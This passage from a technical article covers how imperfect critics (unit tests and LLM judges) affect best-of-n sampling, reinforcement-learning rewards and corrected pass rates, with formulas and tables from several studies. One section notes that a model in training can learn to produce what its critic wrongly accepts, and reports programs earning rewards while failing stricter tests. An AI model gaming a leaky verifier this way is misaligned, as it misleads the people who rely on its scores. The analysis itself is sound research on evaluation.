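Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling FLaws*, found this pattern in an older experiment with unit tests in place of a critic. They drew 200 draft programs per task, kept the first that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and checked it against a much larger set of tests. A right program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8, and giving up earned nothing. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five drafts or fewer for all four models shown, and with high enough penalties it was zero. Most tasks were either easy or hard for a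 given model, so later drafts went mainly to tasks where wrong programs were likely to pass. For the Code Llama and Command models, however, the risk of accepting a wrong program rose much more slowly with extra drafts.

They also found that weaker models wrote more of the wrong programs that passed. Some of those models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many drafts they had.

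### Rewards in training

When a critic's verdicts serve as rewards, the generator can learn only from the part of the signal that Youden's index measures:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled this for GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of solutions, standardizes their rewards, and makes the above-average ones more likely. Let w be the chance that the generator's solution to a problem is wrong. In the simplest version of their model,

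rate of change of w = −η (J / σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, w falls toward zero. If J is zero, w does not move, and if J is negative, the generator gets worse. Errors that leave J positive slow the learning but don't change where it ends. By their estimate, a critic with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

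They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipping unit-test verdicts. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that each trained model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8%.

| J | False acceptance | False rejection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
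| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The gap was 1.4 points, or about eight problems, in one small model with artificial errors. Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous, but their long-run analysis suggests the opposite, because w shrinks faster when there are no false rejections.

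The formula can reconcile the two through σ. On a problem that the generator solves 12.8% of the time, a critic with only false rejections rewards about 4% of solutions, and a critic with only false acceptances rewards 74%. The first critic's rewards vary less, so dividing by σ makes its signal about 2.3 times as strong as the second's. The signals are equally strong when the generator is right half the time, and above that the critic with only false acceptances has the stronger signal. False acceptances may therefore do more harm than false rejections mainly while the generator is still usually wrong.

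Evidence from real critics doesn't settle whether false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with two models as critics. The 4-billion-parameter critic accepted slightly more of the correct programs than the 30-billion one, but a smaller share of the programs it accepted were correct. It also trained a worse generator, with a best reward of 0.704 compared with 0.871. Each critic was used in only one training run and the two differed in other ways, so Gupta and Joshi say that their results do not show false acceptances to be intrinsically more harmful.

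J also omits factors that affect training results. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when random errors reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, against 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although J was higher there, at 0.4. Many training setups also penalize a model for moving too far from the original, but Rad and colleagues switched this penalty off. In their model, the penalty makes J affect final accuracy as well as training speed.

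Most importantly, J treats errors as random, whereas a model in training can learn to produce what its critic wrongly accepts.

This doesn't always happen. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied natural false acceptances by weak unit tests. Of the programs the models wrote while training with these tests, 8.82% earned a reward although they failed stricter tests, and only about half of those were wrong. In parts of the experiment their share stayed flat, neither growing nor dying out as the theory predicts for a positive J. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst of the 250 tasks would remove about half the problem.

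Gupta and Joshi describe an open disagreement over whether a critic used in training should have the highest precision or the highest J. The choice may matter less than it seems. For the invented critic, J is highest at c = 0, where it is 0.66. A user who worries about false acceptances could move c to −0.33, which cuts the false acceptance rate from 17% to 10% and lowers J only to 0.63.

### Correcting a pass rate

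When a critic grades a model, the reported score is usually the share of solutions that it accepts. Let T be the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts and S the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. The accepted solutions include the correct ones that it recognizes and the incorrect ones that it misses:

observed rate = true rate × T + (1 − true rate) × (1 − S)

Solving for the true rate gives

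true rate = (observed rate + S − 1) / (T + S − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) proposed using it for critics in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The denominator is J, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) requires to be nonzero, because a critic that accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often provides no information about the true rate.

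Suppose a critic accepts 90% of a model's solutions, with T = 0.96 and S = 0.25, the figures for a typical critic of feedback on student programs. The true rate of correct solutions is (0.90 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21, or 0.71, so the raw score is 19 points too high.

The answer is very sensitive to S. If S is 0.20, the true rate is 0.63, and if S is 0.30, it is 0.77. This critic would accept 75% of the solutions if all were wrong and 96% if all were right, so the observed rate rises only 21 points as the true rate goes from 0 to 100%. Each point of error in the observed rate therefore becomes almost five points in the corrected one.

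The raw score can also be too low. It overstates the true rate when that rate is below (1 − S) / (2 − S − T) and understates it when the rate is higher. That value is 95% for this critic and 75% for one with 30% false acceptance and 10% false rejection.

A corrected score needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in T and S. With n solutions judged by the critic, and people's labels for m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect ones, the approximate variance of the corrected rate θ is

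[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² S(1 − S)/m₀ + θ² T(1 − T)/m₁] / J²

where p is the observed rate. With n = 1,000 and 100 labels of each kind, the worked example has a 95% interval of about 52% to 91%. Lee and colleagues adjust the formula for small samples, which moves the interval to about 54% to 95%.

It would be better to use those 200 labels on a random sample of the model's own solutions and ignore the critic, which gives an interval of about 65% to 78%. Lee and colleagues found that, when T and S are equal, the correction makes better use of a fixed number of labels only if both are above about 85% and the true rate is in the middle range. None of the seven critics they assessed this way qualified on Chatbot Arena, where the task is to predict which of two responses people prefer, but GPT-4.1-mini did on the AlpacaEval benchmark. The correction also makes sense when the labels already exist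 from earlier work.

### When T and S come from another model

Labels from earlier work usually describe another generator's solutions. The correction still works if the base rate differs, because the formula doesn't use the labeled set's base rate. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where other common corrections became biased. But S tends to fall when a stronger generator makes subtler errors. Suppose a new generator is also right 71% of the time, but the critic catches only 20% of its errors instead of 25%. The observed rate rises to 91.4%, and correcting it with the old S gives 78%, so the new generator appears seven points better only because its errors are harder to spot.

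Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. The table gives Gemma's accuracy lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
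| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Formula, one T and S for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate T and S | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

In biology, the critic's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same T and S put Gemma far behind, with an interval that excluded the true value, and was worse than using the raw scores. In mathematics, the two J values were not clearly different, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead that did not exist.

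PPI++ takes the share of correct answers in a model's own labeled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the critic's pass rates on the unlabeled and the labeled answers. The fraction shrinks toward zero when the critic is uninformative, so a bad critic distorts the estimate less. PPI++ was the only method to get the sign right in biology, but its estimate was about ten points too high. Fiedler recommends reporting T, S and J with intervals for each model, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models.

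### Estimating many critics and generators together

Jain and colleagues use the same equation for 14 critics and 14 generators at once. Each critic judged every generator's feedback on student programs, which gives 196 observed pass rates. They then use regression to estimate the 42 unknowns that best fit these rates: a true rate for each generator, and a T and an S for each critic.

Pass rates alone can't determine these unknowns, because higher true rates for every generator, with suitable changes to every critic's T and S, would produce the same 196 numbers. The regression therefore also penalizes departures from the values found with human labels, and it weights errors in S ten times as heavily as errors in T. With no labeled generators, its maximum error was 15.8 percentage points. With one, it matched the best vote of the 14 critics, and with five, its maximum error fell to 1.2 points.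 Labeling the generators' output took about 200 person-hours for five of the six labeled sets.

The 1.2-point "maximum" error isn't directly comparable with the 2.8 points for the best vote. Jain and colleagues labeled six generators, so calibrating on five leaves one to test. The 1.2 points is the error on that single generator, averaged over the six ways of choosing it, while the 2.8 points is the largest error among all six. The true rates were also close together, from 86.5% to 95.4%. Guessing that the sixth generator's true rate equals the average of the other five, without using any critic, would give an average error of 2.3 points.

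The regression also assumes that each critic's T and S are the same for all generators. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and note that a critic's ability to spot an error may depend on the kind of error or the generator that made it. Their test supports the assumption only for generators much like the labeled ones. Before relying on the estimate for a much stronger generator, a user should label a sample of its solutions and check whether the critic's T and S have changed.
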